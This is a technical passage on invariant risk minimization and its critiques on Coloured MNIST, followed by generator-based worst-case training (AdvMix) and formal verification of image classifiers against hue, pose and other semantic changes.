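Taken alone, IRM's requirement of one decision layer w that is optimal in every environment is easy to satisfy in a useless way. If the representation Φ turns every image into zero, all linear decision layers do equally well everywhere. IRM therefore combines the requirement with accuracy:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e.

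Solving this directly takes a lot of computation, because checking the constraint for one representation requires finding the best decision layer separately in each environment, and the representation changes at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty.

The distance between w and the best decision layer for environment e is an obvious penalty, but it fails in a simple case. "Invariant Risk Minimization" shows why with a regression problem that has one stable variable and one spurious one. Let c be the factor by which the representation multiplies the spurious variable, so that invariance requires c = 0. As c shrinks, the best decision layer compensates by multiplying the same variable by an ever larger number. The penalty therefore jumps at c = 0, and it fades when c becomes very large. Training that follows the penalty's slope would move c away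 from 0.

The slope of the loss gives a better penalty. If w is the best decision layer for an environment, no small change to w lowers the loss there, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w is zero. One loophole remains. Dividing the representation by a thousand and multiplying the decision layer by a thousand leaves every answer unchanged but makes the gradient a thousand times smaller. To close it, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at the number 1 and let the network Φ produce the final score itself. The result is IRMv1, the version that people actually run:

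minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The derivative measures whether multiplying all the network's scores in an environment by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss there. The network is underconfident in that environment if a larger multiplier would help, and overconfident if a smaller one would. The penalty is zero when the network's overall confidence is right in each environment.

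In practice, training estimates the derivative from small batches of images, so the estimate is noisy. Squaring it would add the noise to the penalty, so the algorithm instead multiplies two estimates from separate batches of the same environment.

### Why the penalty falls on colour

The penalty can be worked out by hand for a classifier that uses a single cue. With the usual loss, the score is the log-odds of the label, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that label. Suppose the classifier gives a score of size b to whichever label the cue indicates. If the cue is right in a share p of an environment's images, the derivative in IRMv1 is

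b(σ(b) − p), where σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b))

is the probability the classifier assigns to the indicated label. Apart from the useless choice b = 0, the derivative is zero only when σ(b) = p, which means b = ln(p/(1 − p)).

For colour, this requires b = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in the 80% environment and b = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 in the 90% environment, so no single score satisfies both. For shape, it requires b = ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 in both environments, so a classifier that uses only shape incurs no penalty.

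ERM would give b a compromise value for colour, ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73, which makes the classifier overconfident in the 80% environment and underconfident in the 90% environment. The derivatives are about +0.087 and −0.087, so their squares add up to 0.015. The colour classifier's losses in the two environments add up to 0.85, compared with 1.12 for the shape classifier. The penalty has to make up this difference of 0.28, so λ must exceed about 19 for the shape classifier to have the lower IRMv1 objective. With λ = 1, the colour classifier would still have the lower objective, so the method's success depends on the λ that the user chooses.

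### Other ways of comparing environments

Sagawa and colleagues train on the group with the highest loss. Applying their method here, with the two training environments as the groups, would not stop the classifier from using colour. The 80% environment has the higher loss, and even there colour is five percentage points more reliable than shape. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such worst-case training amounts to ordinary training with the environments reweighted. Colour stays at least 80% reliable under any weighting of the 80% and 90% environments.

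Another family of methods trains the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. This does not rule out colour either. The two labels are about equally common, so about half the images are red in each environment, and a representation that records only colour meets the requirement. Matching the distributions separately within each label does rule out colour, because red digits make up 80% of the images labelled 1 in one environment and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that this conditional matching could in principle solve Coloured MNIST as well as IRM does. It would wrongly penalise shape if one environment contained, for instance, more sevens than the other, because the distribution of shapes would then also differ between environments.

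Later penalties compare other quantities. Krueger and colleagues penalise the variance of the losses across environments, as *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes. In the worked example, the compromise colour classifier has a loss of 0.51 in one environment and 0.34 in the other, whereas the shape classifier has a loss of 0.56 in both. Fishr (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) computes the variance of individual images' gradients within each environment and compares these variances across environments. For the multiplier w above, the variance is b²p(1 − p), which gives 0.16b² and 0.09b² for colour but 0.19b² in both environments for shape.

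These penalties differ in how easily a network can minimise them, but they all rely on colour being more reliable in one environment than in the other.

### How many environments are enough?

Two environments were enough for Coloured MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a general theorem, which requires far more. It assumes that the target is a linear function of some stable variables plus noise, and that the noise averages zero and is independent of those variables. The observed data must be a fixed linear mixture of the stable variables and others, which may correlate with the target in any way. A linear operation must be able to recover the stable variables from this mixture. The representation is also linear, with rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the d observed numbers.

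Under these assumptions, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided there are more than

d − r + d/r

training environments and these differ enough from one another. Two random halves of the same data set do not count as different. Splitting the data by some arbitrary variable does create differences, but it may also introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relationship.

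The networks in the Coloured MNIST experiment received images of 14 by 14 pixels in two colour channels, or 392 numbers. For inputs of this size, the formula would require more than 783 environments with r = 1 and more than 198 with r = 196. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two environments often sufficed in practice, and they leave the explanation to future work. They also tried and failed to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations. The theorem does not apply to Coloured MNIST in any case, because flipping a label differs from adding independent noise, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*

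Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse classification directly and obtain a sharper condition. In their model, the label determines the average values of two sets of features. These averages are the same in every environment for the invariant features but change between environments for the environmental features. If the images are a linear function of the features, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the environmental features exactly when there are more training environments than environmental features.

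With too few training environments, IRM can fail to penalise a classifier that relies on spurious features. Suppose that each digit's colour and border are spurious, noisy signals of the label, with the same level of noise for both signals in every environment. The average strengths of the two signals are 1 and 2 in one environment, and 2 and 1 in the other. Each signal's strength changes between environments, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both, so IRM does not penalise a classifier that uses the sum. That classifier fails if both correlations reverse in the test. A third training environment in which both strengths are 2 would reveal the problem, because the sum would then have a strength of 4, and no weighted sum of the two signals would have the same nonzero strength in all three environments.

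With too few environments, a predictor that uses such combinations meets IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the ideal predictor, so the exact solution to IRM's optimisation problem is not the ideal predictor. Under further conditions, a predictor that uses only environmental features makes fewer training errors than the ideal one. Coloured MNIST has one environmental feature and two environments, which is just enough. A photograph may have hundreds of environmental features, but few image collections come from hundreds of distinct sources.

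For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on images like those in the training environments and uses them on all others. Its penalty is tiny because it so rarely uses these features in training. With 100 environmental features, one version differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four in a million training images. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ERM classifier on nearly every image, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough there, it misclassifies almost all of them.

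This proves that a bad solution exists and that the IRMv1 objective barely distinguishes it from a good one, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction needs environments that hardly overlap, so that the network can recognise which environment an image came from. In Coloured MNIST, red and green versions of every digit occur in all three environments, so the construction can't be used there.

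### How IRMv1 can accept a colour rule

The objection from Kamath and colleagues applies even to problems as simple as Coloured MNIST. In principle, IRM requires every score to mean the same thing in each environment. IRMv1 checks only one average per environment, so it can miss a classifier whose overconfidence on some images cancels out its underconfidence on others.

Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Let shape be wrong 10% of the time, and colour in a share q of images, where q varies between environments. Code the labels as +1 and −1 and use the squared error as the loss. Let the classifier's score have size a when shape and colour agree. When they conflict, let it have size b in the direction of shape. Ignoring colour means a = b. The derivative in IRMv1 is then zero when

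(0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b) + q(a − b)(1 − 0.8(a + b)) = 0.

If this holds for two different values of q, both parts of the sum must be zero, and the equation then holds for every q. One solution is the ideal a = b = 0.8, and another is the useless a = b = 0. But a ≈ 0.956 with b ≈ 0.294 also works, and so does the same pair in reverse. These last two rely heavily on colour, and no number of additional environments can rule them out, because they satisfy the condition in all of them. (Kamath and colleagues credit part of their analysis to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM.)

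The method picks the solution with the lowest training loss. With training environments at q = 0.2 and q = 0.25, that solution depends on colour. The table gives the losses, including those for a test environment in which colour is wrong 90% of the time.

| Predictor | Loss at q = 0.2 | Loss at q = 0.25 | Loss in the test (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full principle | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
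| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Increasing the penalty weight λ makes things worse here, because it moves the solution from the ERM predictor towards one that depends more on colour. Adding environments helps only if it brings the average q to between about 0.29 and 0.71.

In this example, only the predictors' confidence is affected. Shape is the stronger cue in training, so all three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and are equally accurate. Repeating the calculation with other error rates shows that IRMv1's false solutions exist only when shape is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time. They are therefore absent from the original benchmark, Coloured MNIST, where label noise makes shape wrong 25% of the time. The same noise leads ERM to rely on colour.

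Kamath and colleagues then trained real networks on coloured digits with the error rates of the counterexample. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in the test. This is better than the theory predicts for perfect optimisation, but IRMv1 lost the advantage it had over ERM on the original data. When they processed the greyscale digit and the overall colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem, IRMv1 did more clearly worse than ERM.

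Kamath and colleagues raise two further problems. First, even under the full principle, a problem may have several invariant predictors, and the one with the lowest loss in the training environments may have a higher worst-case loss across all environments than another. Second, the frequencies measured in a finite set of images are never exactly equal across environments. Shape might predict the wrong label in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the images in three environments whose true rate is 25%. When they tried these numbers, with similar small deviations for colour, the only predictor that satisfied the condition exactly was the constant zero. If λ is too small, the network keeps using colour, and if λ is too large for the number of images, it learns nothing.

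### Choosing the settings without seeing the test

How, then, should a user choose λ? Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who are also among the inventors of IRM, examined this problem for a whole class of methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven image data sets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total. They then selected among the 20 combinations in three different ways. On Coloured MNIST, with the usual test environment, the average accuracies were:

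| Images used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the other | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Held-out images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

IRM's advantage appears only when settings are chosen using the test environment. On held-out images from the training environments, a network that follows colour scores 85% and an ideal network that ignores it scores 75%, so choosing settings by accuracy on these images rejects the networks that IRM should produce.

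With only two training environments, leaving out one at a time means each network trains on a single environment, so the IRM penalty has no second environment for comparison. Testing on conditions absent from the training data seems more promising, but colour still predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time in the environment left out.

According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM settings in the original experiment to maximise the minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but set those of ERM arbitrarily. The 66.9% accuracy therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a classifier that mostly ignores colour when test data helps guide the choice of settings, but not that someone without test data would find one.

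Kamath and colleagues tested whether the IRM objective itself could be used to choose a network. They trained 100 networks with random settings on the original Coloured MNIST problem, using the squared error, and picked the one with the lowest IRMv1 objective at a large fixed λ. Most IRMv1 networks did better than ERM in the test, but the selected one had a notably higher loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

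Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method of this kind is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings. They allow researchers to choose settings using the test environment as a research tool, provided they declare it and limit their access. In their own study, each method could query the test environment only 20 times and could not use it to decide when to stop training. Someone who could collect labelled images from the test environment would normally add them to the training set. With a few hundred Coloured MNIST images in which colour usually predicts the wrong label, a developer could see that colour is the problem.

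### When IRM has an advantage

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also held out each of the other two environments for testing. With the 90% environment held out, colour gives the correct label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. The average is 45%, so colour is nearly useless on the pooled data. ERM then scored 72.7% in the held-out environment, and IRM 72.0%. With the 80% environment held out, both scored 73.2%. ERM ignores colour well enough when the environments differ so much that the correlations cancel out. IRM is useful in the narrower case where colour correlates with the label in the same direction in every training environment, but to different degrees.

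The reason why a cue predicts the label also matters. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, separate situations in which the relationship between the whole image and its label changes across environments from those in which only the mix of images changes. If only the mix changes, ERM and IRM approach the same solution as the data grow, and they need similar numbers of examples to get there. If the relationship changes, because the label influences the spurious feature or because both have a hidden common cause, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. For certain linear and polynomial models, IRM comes close to the right answer. The number of environments this requires still grows with the size of the input, and grows faster for polynomials of higher degree. (Ahuja and colleagues later corrected an error in one of the proofs and report that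 their main findings did not change.)

They tested this on new versions of Coloured MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. One version has no label flips. It gives each digit a random colour, then keeps most of the images whose colour matches the label and discards most of the others. Colour agrees with the label as often as in the original data, but shape now determines the label completely. IRM and ERM performed similarly on this version. In another version, colour depends on whether the label was flipped, so colour and label share a hidden cause. IRM's test error there was 45%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, while ERM's was about 70%. IRM clearly beat ERM on the original version and on a mixture of the original and hidden-cause versions.

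The version without label flips resembles many photo collections whose labels people assign by looking at the image. In a dialogue in the original paper, two imaginary students had already concluded that such labels usually depend on the image in the same way everywhere, and that this may explain why ERM works so well. However, Ahuja and colleagues' theory assumes enough data. With less data, a network may still rely on colour because colour is easier to learn.

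The IRM penalty may not stop a large network from relying on colour. If the network fits every training image with high confidence, whether by using shape or by using colour and memorising a few exceptions, the loss is close to zero in every environment. Changing the multiplier w slightly then barely changes the loss, so the penalty is also close to zero, whichever cue the network uses.

Results on photographs are consistent with this. One of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's seven data sets contains images from the camera traps that Beery and colleagues used, with each camera location as an environment. With settings chosen on the training environments, ERM reached 47.2% at unseen locations and IRM 47.9%. On DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs, drawings and other kinds of images, ERM reached 41.2% and IRM 35.7%. Averaged over all seven data sets, the figures were 67.0% and 66.0%, and none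 of the other methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. ERM was a strong competitor because, except on the digits, its networks were pretrained ResNet-50s that also trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that such alterations remove features, which helps when they happen to cancel the correlation that varies between environments.

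## Recoloured digits and faces: invariance stated as a set of permitted changes

Randomly recolouring training images weakens the link between colour and label only if some of the new colours contradict it. A fixed recipe for changing colours also can't add make-up to a face or change its skin tone. Gowal and colleagues, at DeepMind, instead used a generative model, a network that turns lists of numbers into images. They declared some of those numbers irrelevant to the label and trained a classifier on images generated from the values of those numbers that it handled worst. Their method, AdvMix (adversarial mixing), doesn't need the separate environments that IRM needs, because the generator makes the images missing from the data.

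### Training on the worst permitted change

Suppose a generator, written dec, draws each image from two lists of numbers: x = dec(z∥, z⊥). The numbers in z∥ may affect the label and those in z⊥ must not. For a digit, z∥ would determine the shape and z⊥ the colour. The permitted changes to an image keep z∥ and replace z⊥ with any other choice z̃⊥ from an allowed set Z⊥. Training then looks for the parameters θ that

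minimise E[ max over z̃⊥ in Z⊥ of L(f_θ(dec(z∥, z̃⊥)), y) ],

where L is the loss. Each image contributes the loss of its worst permitted version, and the label y stays the same for all versions.

A classifier that uses only colour can have a low average loss on the original images, but its worst-case loss is high because the maximum is taken over recoloured images, including each digit in the colours of other digits. Worst-case training on the two environments of Coloured MNIST could not produce this high loss, because neither is an environment in which colour always indicates the wrong label. A generator that can paint any digit in any colour produces that environment.

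The maximum covers far too many possibilities to try one by one, so Gowal and colleagues search for it by projected gradient ascent:

1. Choose a random starting point for z̃⊥.
2. Calculate how the loss would change with each number in z̃⊥, and move every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If z̃⊥ has left the allowed set, move it back to the edge of the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then start again from another random point. Keep the version with the highest loss.

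In training, the search used five starting points and could change each number by at most 0.03 from its starting value. The search can miss the worst version, so the training gives no guarantee about the true maximum.

Gowal and colleagues compared AdvMix with RandMix, a control method that draws z̃⊥ at random instead of searching for the worst case. The comparison separates the benefit of having a generator from the benefit of the search.

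### Coarse and fine layers

In practice, no generator comes with its inputs cleanly divided into relevant and irrelevant numbers, so Gowal and colleagues took the division from the architecture of StyleGAN. StyleGAN builds an image from low to high resolution, with a separate list of numbers, or style, at each stage. The coarse styles, used at low resolution, control features such as the pose of a head, and the fine styles, used at high resolution, mainly control the colour scheme. Combining the coarse styles of one face with the fine styles of another produces the first face in the colours of the second. AdvMix uses the coarse styles as z∥ and the fine styles as z⊥. For faces, the published code uses 18 styles of 512 numbers each, keeps the first eight and replaces the other ten.

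A photograph doesn't come with styles, so the method has to find some that reproduce it. It starts from the average styles and adjusts them in 2,000 steps so that the generated image resembles the photograph in its pixels and the activations it causes in VGG-16, an image classifier. Many different styles produce the same image, but some of them don't mix well with the styles of other images, so at each step the method also swaps in random fine styles and penalises the result if its activations differ too much from those of the photograph. The search takes a lot of computation, but is only done once per image.

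### Ten colours for ten digits

For a controlled test, Gowal and colleagues built a ten-colour version of MNIST. Each digit has its own average colour in the training set, and the colours of individual images vary around it by an adjustable amount. With no variation, colour alone identifies every training digit. The test digits have random colours, so colour doesn't help classify them. Unlike Coloured MNIST, this dataset has no flipped labels, so a classifier that uses shape can ignore colour without losing training accuracy.

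StyleGAN was trained on the same biased training set, which contained no sevens in the typical colour of a three. The set did contain the shape and the colour separately, and mixing styles combined them. AdvMix and RandMix were more accurate at every level of colour variation than the other methods, which included ordinary training and mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels). The gap narrowed as the colours became more varied. Training against small pixel changes also helped somewhat, because these include slight changes of colour.

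AdvMix and RandMix performed almost equally well when the generator drew all ten colours equally often. To separate the two methods' performance, Gowal and colleagues trained the generator on unbalanced data, such as a set consisting mostly of zeros, so that it rarely drew the colours of the other digits. They then made the test harder by using only red, green and blue and replacing the convolutional network with a linear classifier.

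| Colours and classifier | Generator's training data | Random mixing (RandMix) | Worst-case mixing (AdvMix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten colours, convolutional network | Balanced | 99.11% | 99.19% |
| Ten colours, convolutional network | Mostly zeros and ones | 98.87% | 99.07% |
| Ten colours, convolutional network | Mostly zeros | 97.63% | 98.79% |
| Three colours, linear classifier | Balanced | 88.55% | 85.07% |
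| Three colours, linear classifier | 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| Three colours, linear classifier | 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

The unbalanced generator did little harm in the ten-colour test because every colour there contains some red, green and blue, so a network trained on one colour also learns something about the others. Pure red, green and blue have no channel in common. A linear classifier has a separate weight for each pixel in each colour channel, so a pure red digit trains only the red weights. If a third of the test digits were red and the classifier in the bottom row of the table classified 88% of them correctly, it classified only about 36% of the green and blue ones correctly.

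Because of the search, AdvMix's score barely depended on how rare the other colours were. The gradient steps probably changed colours too, despite the small distance they could cover, because having five starting points doesn't fully explain this result. If the generator draws colours as often as they occur in its training data, five draws from the 99.9% red generator include a green or blue digit only 0.5% of the time. RandMix drew such digits twice as often with the 99% red generator and still scored lower than AdvMix.

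With a balanced generator, RandMix beat AdvMix by about 3.5 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can be unstable. Another likely reason is that the test measures average accuracy over random colours, which is what RandMix trains for. AdvMix gives up some average accuracy to do better on the worst colour, and a linear classifier has little capacity to do well on both. AdvMix's search is useful when the generator rarely produces a permitted change.

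### Smiling faces

Gowal and colleagues then tested the method on CelebA without adding any artificial bias. They trained classifiers for smiling and for three other attributes, whose names they withheld because of their sensitive connotations. AdvMix raised smile-detection accuracy from 90.22% to 92.29%, removing 21% of the errors. RandMix reached only 90.36%, so nearly all the gain came from the search. The paper gives no range over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a two-point difference is due to chance.

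They also searched for a misclassified version of every test image, with ten starting points instead of five. An image counts as correct only if the search finds no such version.

| Training method | Smiling: original images | Smiling: after the search | Hardest attribute: original images | Hardest attribute: after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 18.60% | 78.05% | 0.23% |
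| Against small pixel changes (up to 4/255) | 91.11% | 60.93% | 76.61% | 9.74% |
| RandMix | 90.36% | 23.51% | 76.41% | 0.42% |
| AdvMix | 92.29% | 74.55% | 79.47% | 47.95% |

A change in fine style could thus make the ordinary smile detector misclassify more than four in five faces. Its accuracy on the original photographs does not reveal this. On another attribute, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, had about the same accuracy as AdvMix on the original images (85.67% and 85.65%). After the search, accuracy fell to 1.47% for CutMix and 69.55% for AdvMix.

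Even AdvMix is far from invariant. It misclassified some version of roughly one in five of the faces it had classified correctly. These figures also favour AdvMix, because the test used the same generator and the same kind of search as the training. Training against small pixel changes, without using the generator, raised accuracy after the search from 18.60% to 60.93%. Some of the ordinary classifier's failures therefore probably reflect a general sensitivity to small pixel changes rather than reliance on make-up or skin tone.

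The altered images can reveal what a classifier relies on. Brighter skin and rosy cheeks tended to make the ordinary detector classify a face as smiling. Gowal and colleagues think the altered faces look like flash photographs, in which people smile more often. Nobody had labelled the photographs by lighting, so comparing accuracy across labelled groups would have missed this.

### What the method takes for granted

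AdvMix assumes that changing an image's fine style never changes its correct label. This is reasonable for a classifier that detects smiling. But the colour scheme of a portrait includes hair colour, so the same assumption would train a blond-hair detector to ignore hair colour. Because every altered image keeps its original label, training cannot reveal this mistake, and the high worst-case loss would look like a sign of another spurious correlation to remove.

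The generator must also separate the two parts. StyleGAN separates them by resolution, which works for colour but probably not for scenery. The position of a cow and the layout of the field behind it are both coarse features, so replacing the fine styles could turn the grass brown but not move the cow to a beach.

When features don't differ in resolution, someone has to show a network what to separate. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, did this with pairs of images. Two coloured digits of the same shape define "digit", and two of the same colour define "colour". A second network learns to translate an existing network's representation into one block of numbers for each concept, plus a block for everything else, and the translation is reversible. In a network trained to reproduce coloured digits, the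 method estimated that colour needed 19 of the 64 numbers and digit shape needed 12. In a classifier that ignored colour, the estimates were 11 for colour and 22 for shape. If a concept has no ready-made pairs, a user can draw two sketches that differ in that concept, and the method generates training pairs from them.

The generator must also be able to produce the change. AdvMix still worked when green and blue digits made up 0.1% of the generator's training data, but no search can find a colour that the generator can't produce. Large text-to-image models ease this problem because they were trained on far more images than one training set contains. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) uses one to combine the part of an image that determines its label with elements from images of other classes. The method then uses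 the original classifier's outputs to discard badly composed images and retrains the classifier on the rest.

Better image generators don't determine which features are irrelevant. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that finds the regions of an image to which a classifier wrongly attends and generates new training images from them. The method needs no labels for the spurious attribute, but it still needs a standard for which regions the classifier should ignore.

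*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) puts this judgement into the training loop. A "teacher" compares an image with an altered version and decides whether to add the altered version to the training data. In one experiment, the teacher is a person with two buttons. Another teacher is a program that uses a mask of the core features to check whether the alteration touched them. A control teacher decides at random, to test whether the feedback matters or extra images alone are enough. Most of the experiments use an "oracle", a network trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation. This is convenient for research, but anyone who had such data could train the classifier on it directly.

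### A hue change as part of the network

Searches like these can't prove that a classifier meets a specification. Even testing many values of a continuous change, such as a rotation or a shift in hue, leaves gaps. A classifier that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be wrong in between. If the number of permitted changes is finite, testing them all leaves no gaps. If a digit may be only red or green, for example, checking both colours proves that the classifier meets the specification for that digit.

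*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to cover continuous changes of colour. Earlier verification methods put a box around an image that lets each pixel vary independently, which describes changes of hue badly. On a hue circle with a circumference of 6, red is at 0, yellow at 1, green at 2 and blue at 4. As a pixel changes from red to green, its red, green and blue values pass through (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The smallest box containing these points allows any red and green values between 0 and 1, including black, (0, 0, 0). If the background is also black, any part of the digit can vanish, so an 8 could become a 3, and no useful classifier could give the same answer for every image in the box.

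The remedy is to describe the change by the one number that actually varies, the shift ε, and to calculate the pixels from it. A pixel with hue h gets the new red value

R = d · φ(h + ε) + m,

where m is the smallest of the pixel's three colour values and d is the difference between the largest and the smallest. For hues from 0 to 6,

φ(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5),

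where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula keeps red at full strength up to yellow, lowers it to zero at green, and raises it again after blue. Green and blue values have similar formulas.

ReLU is also the standard building block of neural networks, so these formulas can be written as an extra layer, which Mohapatra and colleagues put in front of the classifier. The combined network has a single input, ε, and an existing verifier can bound its outputs over a range of ε without any colour-specific changes.

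The table gives the average certified hue shifts, converted to degrees. The full circle is 360°, so a shift of 180° in either direction covers every hue.

| Classifier | Box around the pixels | With the hue layer | With the hue layer, range split into parts | Shift at which a search found an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, fully connected | 0.2° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 0.4° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
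| German traffic signs, fully connected | 0.9° | 46° | 139° | 143° |

The averages come from 200 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. A certificate of 58° almost covers the change from red to yellow, and one of 139° more than covers the change from red to green. In the last two rows, the proof comes within about ten degrees of the shift where the search found errors, so a better proof could raise the certified shift only slightly. Limited invariance isn't necessarily a defect for the traffic signs, because their colour carries meaning.

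These verifiers replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and the lines fit worse as the range grows, so splitting the range helps. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that whatever a single run certifies for a set of images holds for every weighted average of those images. A single run therefore can't succeed if an average of permitted images looks like something from another class. Certifying each part of the range separately avoids this, but the computing time grows with the number of parts.

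A few parts are enough for hue, but rotation changes pixels much less regularly, so plain splitting would need about 40,000 parts. Sharing some of the calculation between parts made this feasible, but on CIFAR-10 the fully connected network's certificate covered rotations only up to 15° on average, while the search found errors at 38°.

### Following a path through a generator

No short formula describes how an image changes as a head turns. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) joined a trained generator to the classifier and proved properties of the combination. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two points in the generator's latent space, the space of number lists that it converts into images. Points on the straight line between them produce the same face at intermediate angles.

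In pixel space, this line becomes a curve. A verifier that includes averages must also consider the average of the two end images, a blur of two overlapping faces that isn't a face at any angle. Such verifiers couldn't prove anything on a version for MNIST digits. Mirman and colleagues instead follow the curve. A ReLU network turns a straight segment into a chain of shorter segments. A program can track these exactly, but there may be too many to fit in memory. Their method, ApproxLine, therefore encloses groups of small neighbouring segments in boxes and keeps the rest exact.

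For one face, they proved that a detector's answers for 32 of the 40 CelebA attributes stayed constant throughout the turn. For another, they added a moustache and proved that 30 answers stayed constant, including those for "bald" and "young". The answer for "no beard" changed, but they showed that the original answer held for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. Each proof covers infinitely many images, but only those along one line starting from one photograph.

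Later work covers regions around a point in latent space, not just lines. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) trains generators for sheared digits and foggy photographs, then enlarges the region in steps of 0.02 until the verifier can no longer complete a proof within 20 minutes. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) extends verification in latent space to networks that control vehicles from camera images, and covers changes in brightness and motion blur.

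In all these cases, the guarantee depends on the generator. If the "fog" it draws doesn't look like fog, the proof is valid but irrelevant to real fog. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that when a proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. When a proof succeeds, there is no counterexample to inspect, so a bad generator can go unnoticed.

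### AuditAI: certified accuracy over a range

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) turns the idea into a procedure for approving classifiers before use. Its system, AuditAI, runs a list of unit tests, which in software engineering are small checks of one requirement each. One test might require a glasses detector to stay accurate while the head turns within a given range. The auditor writes a specification sheet for the classifier's users, listing the ranges that passed.

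Carrying bounds through a generator and then through a whole classifier makes them very loose. Bharadhwaj and colleagues avoid most of this looseness by giving the classifier and the generator a shared encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers z that the classifier's remaining layers take as input. A unit test selects the part of z that represents, for example, head pose, and lets it vary by up to ε. The interval bounds then pass only through the remaining layers, so no pixels need to be generated. The training loss has one term for accuracy, one for the worst answer that the bounds allow, and one for the quality of the generator.

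The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the method proved the answer correct over the entire range. Each range is a percentage of a reference size that Bharadhwaj and colleagues chose for the data set.

| Task | What varies | 25% range | 50% range | 75% range | 100% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person wear glasses? | Head pose | 99% | 80% | 63% | 52% |
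| Does the person wear glasses? | Expression | 99% | 87% | 71% | 42% |
| Is there vegetation on the tower? | Brightness | 99% | 82% | 65% | 51% |
| Does the X-ray show pneumonia? | Variation within a class | 98% | 88% | 76% | 57% |
| Which of 100 ImageNet classes? | Variation within a class | 80% | 49% | 43% | 11% |

The guarantees are strong for small variations but weak for large ones. Loose bounds may account for some of the failures. On ImageNet, Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that AuditAI covered somewhat larger changes to the image than certified training on pixel changes did. Their introduction gives the verified accuracy in this comparison as 88%, but their results list 88% as the verified error, which leaves only 12% of the images certified.

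A range of variation is worth certifying only if the generator still produces believable images within it. In a study with 2,000 judgements per range, people tried to tell real chest X-rays from generated ones. They did little better than guessing up to the 50% range, but were right more than 70% of the time when the range was double the reference size. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that certificates for such unrealistic images don't belong on the specification sheet. At the 50% range, the largest at which the generated X-rays fooled people, certified accuracy was fairly high, at 88% for pneumonia.

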